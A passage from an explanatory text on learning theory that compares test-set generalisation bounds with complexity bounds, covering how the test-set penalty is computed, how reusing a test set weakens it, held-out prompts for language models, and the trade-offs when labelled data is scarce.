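$$\hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 fresh examples, the second term is 0.012 at 95% confidence, whether the model is a threshold on a line or a network with a trillion parameters, and however it was trained. If the model makes no mistakes on the test set, a direct calculation lowers the bound to 0.0003.

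The test examples must be independent draws from the distribution of interest and must not have been used to train or choose the model. Choosing the best of 100 finished models on the same test set raises the penalty from 0.012 to 0.019. If people keep adjusting a model in response to its test results, the number of models they could have produced is much harder to count, and the test set gradually becomes training data.

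Zhu and colleagues prove a test-set version of their theorem and use this version to measure how well a model trained on one task does on another. The description length $C$ does not appear in it because the model does not depend on the new prompts. With 4,096 new prompts and 64 answers to each, the penalty is 0.024, less than half of the smallest penalty in the table. Holding out 4,096 prompts would use less than 1% of any of their four training sets.

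Holding out data is a bigger drawback when examples are scarce. With 100 labelled examples, setting aside 50 gives a penalty of 0.17 and leaves only half the data for training. A complexity bound lets the learner train on all 100, but for a finite class its penalty is smaller than 0.17 only if the class has fewer than 20 rules. A complexity bound with a larger penalty may still be useful, because the extra training data can produce a better model.

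Complexity bounds can also provide information that a test set cannot. A worst-case bound gives a sufficient sample size before anyone has collected data, and a uniform bound covers every hypothesis in the class, including one the user picks later for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Gastpar and colleagues describe validation as an after-the-fact measurement that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises, whereas a good bound predicts behaviour under many conditions and can guide the design of new methods. A bound that correctly predicts the effect of more data or a wider network can be useful for that purpose even if it is too large to certify any single model.
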